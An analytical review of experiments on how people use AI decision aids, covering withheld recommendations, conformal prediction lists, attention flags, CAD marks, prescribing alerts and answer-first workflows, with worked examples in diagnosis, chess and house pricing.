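Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their participants' confidence ratings point to a simpler possibility, that the threshold stays the same and the AI's answer makes people more confident. Suppose someone answers whenever she feels at least 50% sure. Without AI, she feels 30% sure of the color of a turtle in an animated film and says "I don't know". After seeing the AI's answer, "yellow", she feels 76% sure and responds. Her threshold was 50% both times, but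 she gave the AI's answer too much weight as evidence.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism, but suggest trust in the AI as one possibility. Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be outsourcing the judgment rather than weighing a second opinion. That would be copying, which can happen even when a person's own standards stay the same. To test whether standards fell, researchers could compare how often people with and without AI decline to answer when they report the same confidence. If people with AI decline less often at, for example, 40% confidence, they have lowered their threshold.

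If people trust the AI too much, designers might be able to restore their caution just by giving them accurate information about how often it is wrong. But if merely seeing an answer makes people readier to commit themselves, a warning may not help much, and the case for leaving the answer out is stronger.

Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who could see an AI's answer with people who had no AI, but did not test a tool that withholds its answer. Their experiments therefore support the worry about recommendations without showing that an evidence display would avoid the problem. A display could give people good reason to answer, but it could also make them feel better informed than they are. The film questions would suit a direct test in which one group sees the AI's answer, another sees a few stills from the film without an answer, and a third gets no help. If some stills did not show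 the detail in question, the researchers could see whether people shown those stills still said "I don't know".

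## Can a tool that gives no conclusion still steer the decision?

A tool that withholds its recommendation can still steer the decision, because someone has chosen which findings to show, which options to list and how to word them. People may come to depend on those choices instead. The display may reveal the hidden answer, present misleading evidence, omit something important or use wording that favours one conclusion.

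### Working out the hidden answer

A doctor can work out a hidden prediction by adding up the weights of evidence if all diagnoses start out equally likely. The same was at least approximately true of Le and colleagues' house-price display, because they used equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses.

The researchers taught the group that saw evidence for an unnamed prediction how to identify it. They told this group that they were hiding the prediction to avoid biasing people, but then used a practice question to show how to work it out. The house in the question was 58 years old, with average construction and two fireplaces, and all the weights were positive. According to the worked answer, the prediction could not be "high" because the construction was only average. It could not be "low" because the house's age would then have counted more strongly for that prediction and the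 fireplaces would have counted against it. That left "medium", which was both the model's prediction and the correct price.

In the test, participants who saw the evidence for all three prices agreed with the model much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If they had just picked the price with the most evidence, they would have agreed with the model about equally often in both cases. Weaker evidence for the houses the model got wrong is unlikely to explain the difference, because Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was very certain about half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Participants probably used their own knowledge of houses to reject some of the wrong answers. A display can reveal the hidden recommendation without making people follow it every time.

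### Evidence that points to the wrong answer

That knowledge did not help participants with one high-priced house in the experiment that asked for written reasons. Everyone who saw the full display classed the house as medium-priced. Every feature counted in favour of a medium price, and the display showed strong evidence against a high one. Le and colleagues call this evidence "deceptive". The instructions had warned participants that the tool could be wrong about the evidence and that they might sometimes want to rely on their own intuition.

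The main experiment used the same 12 houses and gives a little evidence on whether people would have made this mistake anyway. All 101 people who saw the evidence for all three prices gave the model's answer for at least one of the six houses it got wrong. At least one of the 99 people who saw evidence for an unnamed prediction never gave the model's wrong answer, on this house or any other. So people could avoid the mistake, but we don't know how many did.

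The researchers' choices may also have influenced participants in less obvious ways. They showed participants six of the 28 features in their housing data, and told them that construction quality, age and location were more important than the other three because these are harder to change. Some participants repeated this when explaining their decisions. One called these "the most important features", and another mentioned "the three more important factors". The advice may have been sensible, but the participants presented it as their own reasoning, though it came from the tool's designers.

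### What people miss when a list is incomplete

People find it harder to question an omission than misleading evidence they can see. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. Their diagram covered the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems".

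Some people saw the full diagram, while others saw one with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated what share of starting failures each branch in their diagram caused. The instructions said that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share assigned to "other" | Share that "other" should have received |
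|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds the shares that people with the full diagram gave to "other" and to the removed branches. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the removed branches' entire share to "other". Students whose diagram lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches moved only about a sixth of that share. They assigned most of the rest to causes still in the diagram, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

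The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, but Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems too harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other". This figure is uncertain because one group had only 13 mechanics and the other 16, but it fits the later study *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still did not fully adjust.

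In a second study, people who saw an incomplete diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. A doctor who sees a short list of possible complications might similarly underestimate the chance that something will go wrong.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when the diagram split it into two. A doctor might therefore give more weight to bleeding and scarring if a display lists them separately than if it combines them under "skin damage".

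In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why people fail to adjust for missing branches. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, may find the categories vague and count missing causes under the remaining headings, or may trust the diagram to include everything important. These explanations call for different remedies. A warning that the list is incomplete might help a doctor who trusts it too much, but not one who can't think of the missing diagnosis.

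### Short lists with a statistical guarantee

A method called conformal prediction produces short lists, or "prediction sets", with a guarantee about how often they contain the right answer. Suppose a hospital wants lists of diagnoses that include the right one at least 90% of the time. It could build them as follows:

1. Run the model on 99 past lesions with known diagnoses.
2. Give each lesion a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. High scores mean the model did badly.
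3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as a cut-off. Say that it is 0.85.
4. For each new lesion, list every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less. These are the diagnoses to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

In general, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases and α is the error rate the hospital will accept. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The guarantee is:

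P(the right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The lists are longer when the model is less certain. If it gives the three diagnoses probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, the doctor sees all three. If it gives basal cell carcinoma 80%, melanoma 12% and actinic keratosis 8%, the doctor sees only basal cell carcinoma. That amounts to a recommendation, which is wrong if the lesion is a melanoma.

The guarantee allows this because it is an average over all cases. If 5 lesions in every 100 are melanomas, a tool could leave melanoma off the list for all 5 and still be right 95% of the time. The guarantee also assumes new cases come from the same mix as past ones, so it may fail if the hospital starts seeing different patients.

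It is also unclear how a doctor should use such a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one is "underdefined". For example, a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy would want to know whether the model gives melanoma a probability of 16% or 48%, but a list containing basal cell carcinoma and melanoma looks the same in both cases.

### Do the lists help?

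Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these lists on 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal list. The researchers made the two kinds of list about equally likely to contain the right answer, and told participants how likely that was.

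People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than people with three-item lists or no help. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three-item lists. The table gives more detail about the conformal lists.

| Task | Average length of list | Lists with the right answer | Answers people chose from the list | Accuracy of the model's first choice |
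|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 94% | 95% | 83% |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 92% | 92% | 67% |
| Names | 1.8 | 98% | 99% | 91% |

This is good evidence that short lists can help, but weaker evidence that withholding a recommendation does. In an unplanned analysis, Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal lists improved accuracy most when they contained only one item, in which case the tool was withholding nothing.

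The trial also had no group that saw a single recommendation every time. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people with either kind of list, so participants would have done better if they had seen it and always copied it. An earlier study by Babbar and colleagues did compare conformal lists with single predictions, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that its researchers hand-picked the images, partly to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong.

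### When the right answer is not on the list

Participants in the trial could choose answers that were not on the list, but rarely did. With conformal lists, people chose a listed answer about as often as the list contained the right one. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of the lists may have helped people judge when to trust them.

However, the two shares could match even if people had no idea which lists were wrong. On the emotion task, about 8 lists in 100 lacked the right answer, and participants chose an answer outside the list about 8 times in 100. If they had done so at random, they would have rejected fewer than one of the 8 faulty lists on average. A better test would measure accuracy only on the lists that lacked the right answer.

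The evidence is firmer for the object task, where about 5% of the three-item lists lacked the right answer but participants went outside the list only 3% of the time. So participants must have chosen a wrong answer from the list in at least two-fifths of the cases where the right one was missing.

Cresswell and colleagues also compared results by type of object. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with conformal lists tended to do worse on these than people with no help. This analysis was exploratory too, but it suggests that a bad list can mislead people who would otherwise have recognised the object.

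Going beyond the list was fairly easy in the trial, because all the possible answers stayed on the screen and participants learned the correct one after every question. A doctor whose list omits melanoma has to think of it herself, and if she doesn't, she might not find out for months.

Straitouri and colleagues propose a stricter design that allows experts to choose only from the list, so the expert is certain to be wrong whenever the right answer is missing. Their method sets the list's error rate to maximize the expert's overall accuracy, accepting these mistakes in exchange for fewer on other cases. That trade might be reasonable for sorting photographs, but it would be hard to defend if the missing answers were mostly melanomas.

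### Summaries and wording

A language model that summarises a patient's records also has to leave things out. Its summary might open with the bleeding, mention the change of colour only in passing, and omit the family history of melanoma. Comparing the summary with the records would show the change in emphasis, but not whether it affected a diagnosis. To test that, researchers would need to give doctors different summaries of the same records and compare their decisions.

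The same distinction applies to writing assistants. If a doctor accepts a suggested sentence for a referral letter, the assistant has changed the letter, but she may still hold her original view. Researchers would have to ask for her diagnosis separately and compare it with the diagnoses of doctors who wrote the letter without suggestions.

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, measured people's choices between two options, such as two apartments or two medicines. Participants revealed one fact at a time. Some could take notes and ask a language model to summarise them, but the model gave no recommendation. Its summaries covered only the main points for one group and kept the details for another. A third group had no assistant.

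The first experiment had 54 participants. Those with the assistant chose the better option more often than those without it, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary. In a second experiment with another 54 people, choices were also more accurate and more confident with the assistant.

The style of summary may have affected how long people kept searching. In the first experiment, when the most important facts came late, 80% of people with detailed summaries read more than they needed to, compared with 64% of people with short ones. But the groups had only 15 and 22 people, and the difference in when they stopped was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

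This was a mild test of whether summaries can steer people. Quan and Chin instructed the model to restate the notes impartially, and participants had already read every fact in them. One participant still worried that the facts could be "skewed and biased". A summary can mislead people much more easily when they haven't read the original documents. The assistant also asked people what they still needed to know, so the improvement in their choices may have come from that question or from taking notes.

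Clearer evidence shows that the wording of a question can change people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups how deadly various conditions were, wording the question differently for each group. The researchers then converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected. For heart attacks, people who estimated how many of every 100,000 patients die gave an average of about 13,000. People who estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to about 130. The true figure was 16,250.

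The two questions are equivalent, yet the answers differed by a factor of about 100. Unfamiliar ratios are hard to work with, which may explain some of the difference, and experts might do better. The participants also made estimates, not decisions. Even so, the wording of a tool's question about a patient's chances could by itself influence a doctor's answer.

### Do people choose better evidence without a tool?

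People also overlook things and focus on the wrong evidence when they work alone. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought accidents caused as many deaths as diseases, when diseases caused about 15 times as many. Two newspapers they examined had published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates closely followed the newspapers' coverage, even after the researchers accounted for how common each cause of death was. They note that newspapers may also respond to what the public considers important. Similarly, a doctor without a tool relies on the cases she happens to remember.

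A display can therefore be useful even if it sometimes leaves out an important finding. Suppose that:

- unaided doctors miss the important finding in a share u of cases
- the display omits it in a share d of cases
- doctors with the display miss it in a share m of the cases where the display omits it, and a share k of the cases where the display includes it.

Doctors with the display miss fewer important findings if:

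d × m + (1 − d) × k < u

For example, suppose unaided doctors miss 30% of important findings, and doctors with the display miss 80% of those it omits and 5% of those it includes. If the display omits 10% of the important findings, doctors who use it will miss 12.5% in total. If it omits 40%, they will miss 35%. With these numbers, doctors miss more with the display than without it once it omits more than a third of the important findings.

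The experiments on omissions don't provide all of these quantities. The car diagram results compare incomplete diagrams with complete ones, so they can't show whether an incomplete diagram is worse than none. Cresswell and colleagues included unaided people and found that the lists helped overall, but that result combines good lists with faulty ones.

A direct test would give all participants the full case file and divide them into three groups: one with no tool, one with a complete display, and one with a display that omitted a decisive fact. If people with the incomplete display found the missing fact less often than people with no tool, that would show the display discouraged them from searching. If they found it just as often, the display would have failed to help with that fact but done no harm.

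A shared tool could weaken second opinions even if it made each doctor more reliable. If two doctors each overlook a finding 20% of the time, independently of each other, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. If both instead rely entirely on a display that omits the finding 10% of the time, each will miss it half as often as before, but both will miss it 10% of the time instead of 4%.

### Can designers reduce the steering?

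Telling people that a list is incomplete does not solve the problem. Everyone in the car experiment read such a warning and had a line for other causes, but most still failed to account for the missing branches. Because everyone saw the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Designers can also show people the original material, though the evidence from fact-checking on whether this helps is mixed. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, at least at first, but raw search results did not. In research by Warren and colleagues, most participants opened the original documents when there were only two and both were on the same screen as the claim. Original material is probably most useful when it is short and easy to reach, unlike a patient's full medical record.

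Another option is to show evidence from several sources. Jain and colleagues tried something similar by showing workers two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts, but this did not improve on unaided judgment. Le and colleagues tested a display that also gave evidence for competing answers, but all of it came from one model. For the misleading house, that model produced both the evidence for a medium price and the evidence against a high one. A second source is more useful if it tends to make different mistakes, as a separate model trained on different data might.

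Finally, a tool can ask people what is missing. After each summary, Quan and Chin's assistant asked participants what mattered most to them or what they still needed to find out. This is a sensible way to encourage people to look beyond the display, but the experiments did not test whether it helped them find a fact the tool had left out. It might not help a doctor who has never considered melanoma, because she may answer that she needs nothing more.

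## Does it help to flag a gap or a critical moment without saying what to do?

If a tool prompts a doctor to consider what else she needs to know, she still has to think of the missing item herself. A flag is more specific because it marks something that needs attention, but the doctor decides how to respond.

Flags come in three kinds. A "look here" flag marks a place, a case or a moment, as when software circles the lower edge of a lesion. A gap flag reports that something is missing, such as a magnified image. A conflict flag shows evidence against a conclusion the doctor has already entered. If she has typed "basal cell carcinoma", it might show that the lesion has recently changed colour.

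These flags also reveal different amounts about the software's conclusion. Circling an edge shows that the software found something suspicious there. Flagging a missing image requires only a list of what the record should contain, not a diagnosis. Disputing the doctor's conclusion requires some reason to think it is wrong, and if only two diagnoses are possible, the objection reveals the software's answer.

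### Telling chess players that a move matters

Chess is a good place to test "look here" flags because the software's advice is extremely accurate and researchers can score every move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. Poulidis's CV lists the study as a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked such moments without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

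Action signals, which showed players the best move, improved the flagged move most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Attention signals made players slow down and think at the flagged move. They improved that move by less, but players also did better in the moves that followed. Both kinds of signal were better than no help, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of action signals.

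Experts made much better use of attention signals than novices did. For experts, flagging a critical moment in this way gave over 70% of the benefit of action signals, which show the move. Weaker players often needed to see the move, probably because a flag helps only players who can then find a good move themselves.

The researchers think action signals made players put in less effort and left them unprepared for the next decision. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

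There is another possible explanation, which does not involve laziness. The best move for a chess engine may lead to a position that a person cannot handle. As *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out, recommending an expert model's move implicitly assumes that the player will continue perfectly. If the tool can intervene only once, it should instead choose the move with the highest value given how the person is likely to play afterwards:

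Engine's choice: the move that maximises V(perfect play)

Choice for this player: the move that maximises V(this player's own play)

V is the expected result from the position after the move, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose one move is worth 0.9 with perfect play but only 0.5 for a club player, because she would have to follow it with several precise moves. A quieter move is worth 0.7 with perfect play and 0.6 for her. The engine would recommend the first move, but she would do better with the second.

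The two explanations suggest different remedies. If players stop thinking when they see a move, the tool should withhold it. If the move leads them into positions they don't understand, the tool could recommend moves that suit them better. Researchers could test the explanations by giving some players the engine's best move and others a move chosen for their level. If play then declined equally in both groups, reduced effort would be the more likely cause.

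An attention signal also gives a player information, besides encouraging effort. She learns that the current position deserves ten minutes rather than one, which nobody would tell her in an ordinary game. The software had to analyse the position to provide that information. Random flags would also make people pause, but they might only waste their time.

In a later study described in *Research platform overview*, chess students played an engine matched to their level and received automatic alerts in critical positions. Some could also ask the software to reveal the move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that over three months, students with automatic help alone improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also request help. This is evidence against adding an answer button for people who are learning, but because both groups had alerts,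 it doesn't show whether alerts are better than nothing.

### How silence comes to mean "nothing here"

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the closest equivalent in medicine to an attention signal. It marks suspicious regions on a scan without giving a diagnosis. A radiologist has to decide what each mark means, and also search the rest of the image because the software misses some cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied what happens to those missed cancers. Twenty professional readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, and 19 others examined the same sets without it. Thirty sets contained cancer, including many chosen because the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly. Readers with CAD detected fewer cancers on average than those without it, and the difference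 was greatest for cancers without a correct mark.

The two groups had different readers, so some of the difference between them may reflect skill. The researchers ran the second group later, to follow up a surprising result from the first. The software also failed on an unusual share of the cases, so the overall result does not show how CAD would perform in a clinic. But the result does suggest that a missing mark can make a reader less likely to find a cancer than she would be without the software.

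In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eye movements of 47 people without medical training as they searched for targets hidden in noisy images. The simulated CAD marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless objects. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. People became better overall at detecting targets, but they searched less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than people without CAD did. In the second experiment, the marks helped people identify objects rather than locate them. People again searched less of the image, but they were not significantly worse at finding unmarked targets.

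Searching less is partly a sensible response, because the absence of a mark is evidence. Suppose a share p of lesions are melanomas, and a tool marks a share s of the melanomas and a share f of the harmless lesions. Then:

P(melanoma | no mark) = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a doctor uses a tool as accurate as Drew's simulated one to examine 1,000 lesions, 100 of which are melanomas. The tool marks 75 of the melanomas and 90 of the harmless lesions. Of the 165 marked lesions, 45% are melanomas, compared with 3% of the 835 unmarked ones. If her time is limited, she has good reason to spend more of it on the marked lesions.

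On her own, she would have found 80 of the melanomas. If she examines only the marked lesions, she can find at most 75. If she recognises every marked melanoma and examines the unmarked lesions as carefully as before, she could find 95, provided the melanomas the tool missed are no harder to spot than the rest. The tool's benefit therefore depends on her continuing to examine the unmarked lesions, even though she will usually find nothing there.

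CAD's record in American clinics was disappointing. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared screening results for 323,973 women. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and they correctly cleared about the same share of healthy women either way. The study was not randomised, and the software predated modern deep learning.

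Flags can be more helpful when the software is better. The colonoscopy software that helped doctors find adenomas in more patients works by marking places on the screen for the doctor to assess, and it is the strongest clinical evidence that a "look here" flag can help. The later Swedish mammography trial also had good results, but its AI system both marked suspicious regions and determined how many radiologists would read each scan, so the results can't be attributed to the marks alone.

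Flags may work differently in chess and mammography because what a chess player learns from studying a critical position can also help her with the next few moves, when most of the pieces are still where they were. A radiologist who studies a marked spot learns little about the opposite side of the breast, and attending to that spot can leave her less attention for other areas.

### Highlights that come with an answer

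Some tools highlight part of a text or image and also give a recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this combination with 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it acknowledged the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or ineffective. Depending on the condition, it also highlighted the words it identified as meeting the standard, wrote out its reasoning, or did both.

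Each participant judged 20 examples in each condition, and the AI was right about 16 of them. The table combines the results for tutors and other participants.

| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Label only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% |
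| Label, highlights and reasoning | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), but highlighting did not (p = 0.482). People without AI made the same mistakes 53% of the time, so the label added only about 18 points and the written reasoning about another 6. The reasoning also significantly reduced under-reliance. This largely offset the increase in over-reliance, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

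A highlight may be less persuasive than a paragraph because it points to words without arguing for a conclusion. But the highlights always came with the AI's label, so participants could ignore the highlights and follow the label. The experiment supports choosing highlights over written reasoning when a tool must give a recommendation and over-reliance is the main concern. It does not show how people would use highlights without a label. People also took longer with highlights, about 11 to 13 seconds per judgment compared with 6 to 7 seconds with the label alone.

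### Alerts that object to a decision

Prescribing software usually raises an alert after a doctor enters a medicine, so its alerts are conflict flags. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients. Each case listed the medicines to prescribe, including one that was unsafe for that patient.

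The students worked through some cases with correct alerts, some with faulty alerts and some with no alert system. When the alerts were faulty, the software failed to flag the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead. Students could consult a reliable drug reference on the same system throughout, and the researchers told them to check it because the alerts were occasionally wrong.

| Alert system | Cases in which students missed the unsafe medicine | Cases in which students left out the safe medicine used for comparison |
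|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

When the alert was correct, it prevented most of the errors students would otherwise have missed. When it was false, students usually removed a medicine the patient needed. The alert's design may have contributed to this, because students could either remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it, and removing it took less effort.

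Students missed far more errors when a faulty alert system failed to warn them than when they had no alert system, although neither screen showed a warning about the unsafe medicine. In the cases without a system, the researchers told students that nothing was checking their prescriptions. In the faulty cases, students could take the missing alert to mean that the software had checked the medicine and found it safe.

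However, the missing alerts may not have caused all of that increase. Every case with a missing alert also had a false one, and students who had just removed the wrong medicine may have thought they had found the problem. Separating these effects would have required some cases with only a missing alert and others with only a false one.

Despite these errors, fairly unreliable alerts could still reduce the number of unsafe prescriptions. Students caught 50.9% of unsafe medicines without alerts, 91.7% when the alert was correct and 22.2% when it was missing. If software flags a share s of unsafe medicines, students with it catch more when:

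0.917s + 0.222(1 − s) > 0.509

This is true if s is above about 41%. The calculation assumes that students would trust silence equally whether the software caught half the errors or nearly all of them. It also ignores that false alerts would cause patients to lose medicines they need, which could make a system with the same detection rate harmful overall.

Lyell and colleagues found no clear sign that interruptions or longer case histories made students more prone to automation bias. If people copy software mainly because they are overloaded, we would expect both to increase it. But the longer cases may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed about half the errors in both short and long cases. Real prescribing differs from the experiment in how often alerts appear. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006)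 reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The students saw only a few alerts, all relevant, so they had less reason to ignore them.

Other conflict flags respond to a person's reasoning instead of a single order. *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain et al., 1999) evaluated software for blood-bank workers who identify antibodies in a patient's blood to find compatible blood for a transfusion. The workers marked up test results on the screen and reached their own answers. The software, known as a critiquing system, flagged and explained the problem if they ruled out an antibody incorrectly or gave an answer that did not fit the data.

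Workers who received critiques made significantly fewer errors on the cases the software could handle than workers who used the same system without them. On the one case outside the software's competence, they did no worse than the others. This is encouraging because most designs in earlier experiments harmed performance when the tool was wrong. But this was a single case with few workers, and it would take many more to show that critiques are safe when a problem is outside the software's competence.

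The prescribing results show that it is not enough for a tool to wait until a person has acted. Lyell's students entered medicines from a list they were given, so many may have had no firm view of their own when an alert appeared. The blood-bank workers had already analysed the test results when the software flagged a problem with their answer. A critique probably works best when the person has done enough of the work to judge whether it is right.

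### Flags for missing information

A gap flag avoids some problems with the other two kinds. "No magnified image on file" does not direct a doctor to one part of the skin or mark her diagnosis as wrong. It is also more helpful than a general warning that a list is incomplete, because it identifies what she lacks. Such a warning did little for people who saw fault trees with branches missing.

None of the experiments above tested a gap flag by itself, so they cannot show whether one would make a doctor's diagnosis more accurate. The safest inference from them is that if a tool usually reports missing information, a doctor may take the absence of a flag to mean that the record is complete. If the tool had not checked for a family history of melanoma, for example, she might be less likely to ask about it than if she had no tool.

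The benefits found in chess are less certain to carry over to gap flags. Chess players had all the information they needed on the board and only had to think harder, whereas a doctor who learns that an image is missing must obtain it and interpret it correctly. Knowing where to look was not enough in the prescribing experiment. Students without alerts were told to use the drug reference to find errors, but they still missed about half.

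Missing information, too, is worth flagging only if it could change the decision. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is at least 20%, and magnified images show irregular pigment in 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless lesions. If she thinks the probability is 10%, irregular pigment would raise it to 31% and regular pigment would lower it to 3%. The image could lead her to order a biopsy, so the flag is useful. If she thinks the probability is 2%, even irregular pigment would raise it only to about 8%, so she would not order a biopsy either way and the flag would waste her time.

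A designer could reduce such interruptions by having the tool flag a missing image only when melanoma is plausible according to its model. But a doctor who understood this rule would learn something about the hidden prediction from each flag, and she could take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Flagging every missing image would reveal nothing about the prediction, but it would interrupt her more often.

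Tools that list untested alternatives are harder to classify. The message "You have not considered melanoma" points out a gap in the doctor's reasoning, but it also names a diagnosis. A tool that lists every serious diagnosis she has left out works like a checklist, while one that lists only the diagnosis its model ranks as most likely is in effect recommending it.

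## Does it help to make people decide before they see the recommendation?

The blood-bank workers could judge a critique because they had already worked out their own answer. A human-first workflow, in which people give their own judgment before they see the recommendation, is meant to put them in the same position.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgment at the moment of decision and makes a person reason about the case. Doctors used such steps long before they had AI, including checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people decide whether to follow the advice based on a general impression of how competent the AI is, and rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation. If that is right,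 better explanations will do little unless something makes people think about them.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

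The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, people answered, then saw the AI's suggestion and could update their answer. In the second, a 30-second message said that the AI was processing the image, which gave people time to form their own idea. In the third, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In some cases, this second group also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

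| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Over-reliance on the AI's full suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

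Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, but not on its full suggestion. It also made people significantly more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy across all meals. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. This loss of 5 points on three-quarters of the meals roughly cancelled out the gain of 19 points on the quarter where the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same for a more accurate AI, forcing would start to reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right about four times in five.

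When the AI was wrong, people using forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI. This is surprising for those who answered before seeing the AI's advice. If their first answers were as good as those of the no-AI group, some of them probably gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The paper reports only combined figures for the three forcing designs, so readers can't check this.

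The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this does not show that they work equally well. Each participant used only two of the nine versions in the experiment, three of which the paper does not report. On average, fewer than 50 people tried each version.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The group averages support this only in part. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the immediate designs (2.95 compared with 2.64). Trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78) were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who trusted the system more performed worse when it was wrong. Trust may have made them careless,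 but people who failed to notice the AI's mistakes would also have had less reason to distrust it.

### Who benefits from being made to think?

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and divided participants into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of meals on which people made both choices correctly from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Only the increase in the higher half was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped people who liked to think hard.

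The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The paper reports no direct test of whether one half gained more than the other, and a rough calculation from its standard errors suggests that the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). For the choice of ingredient alone, both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. Neither half did significantly better across all meals.

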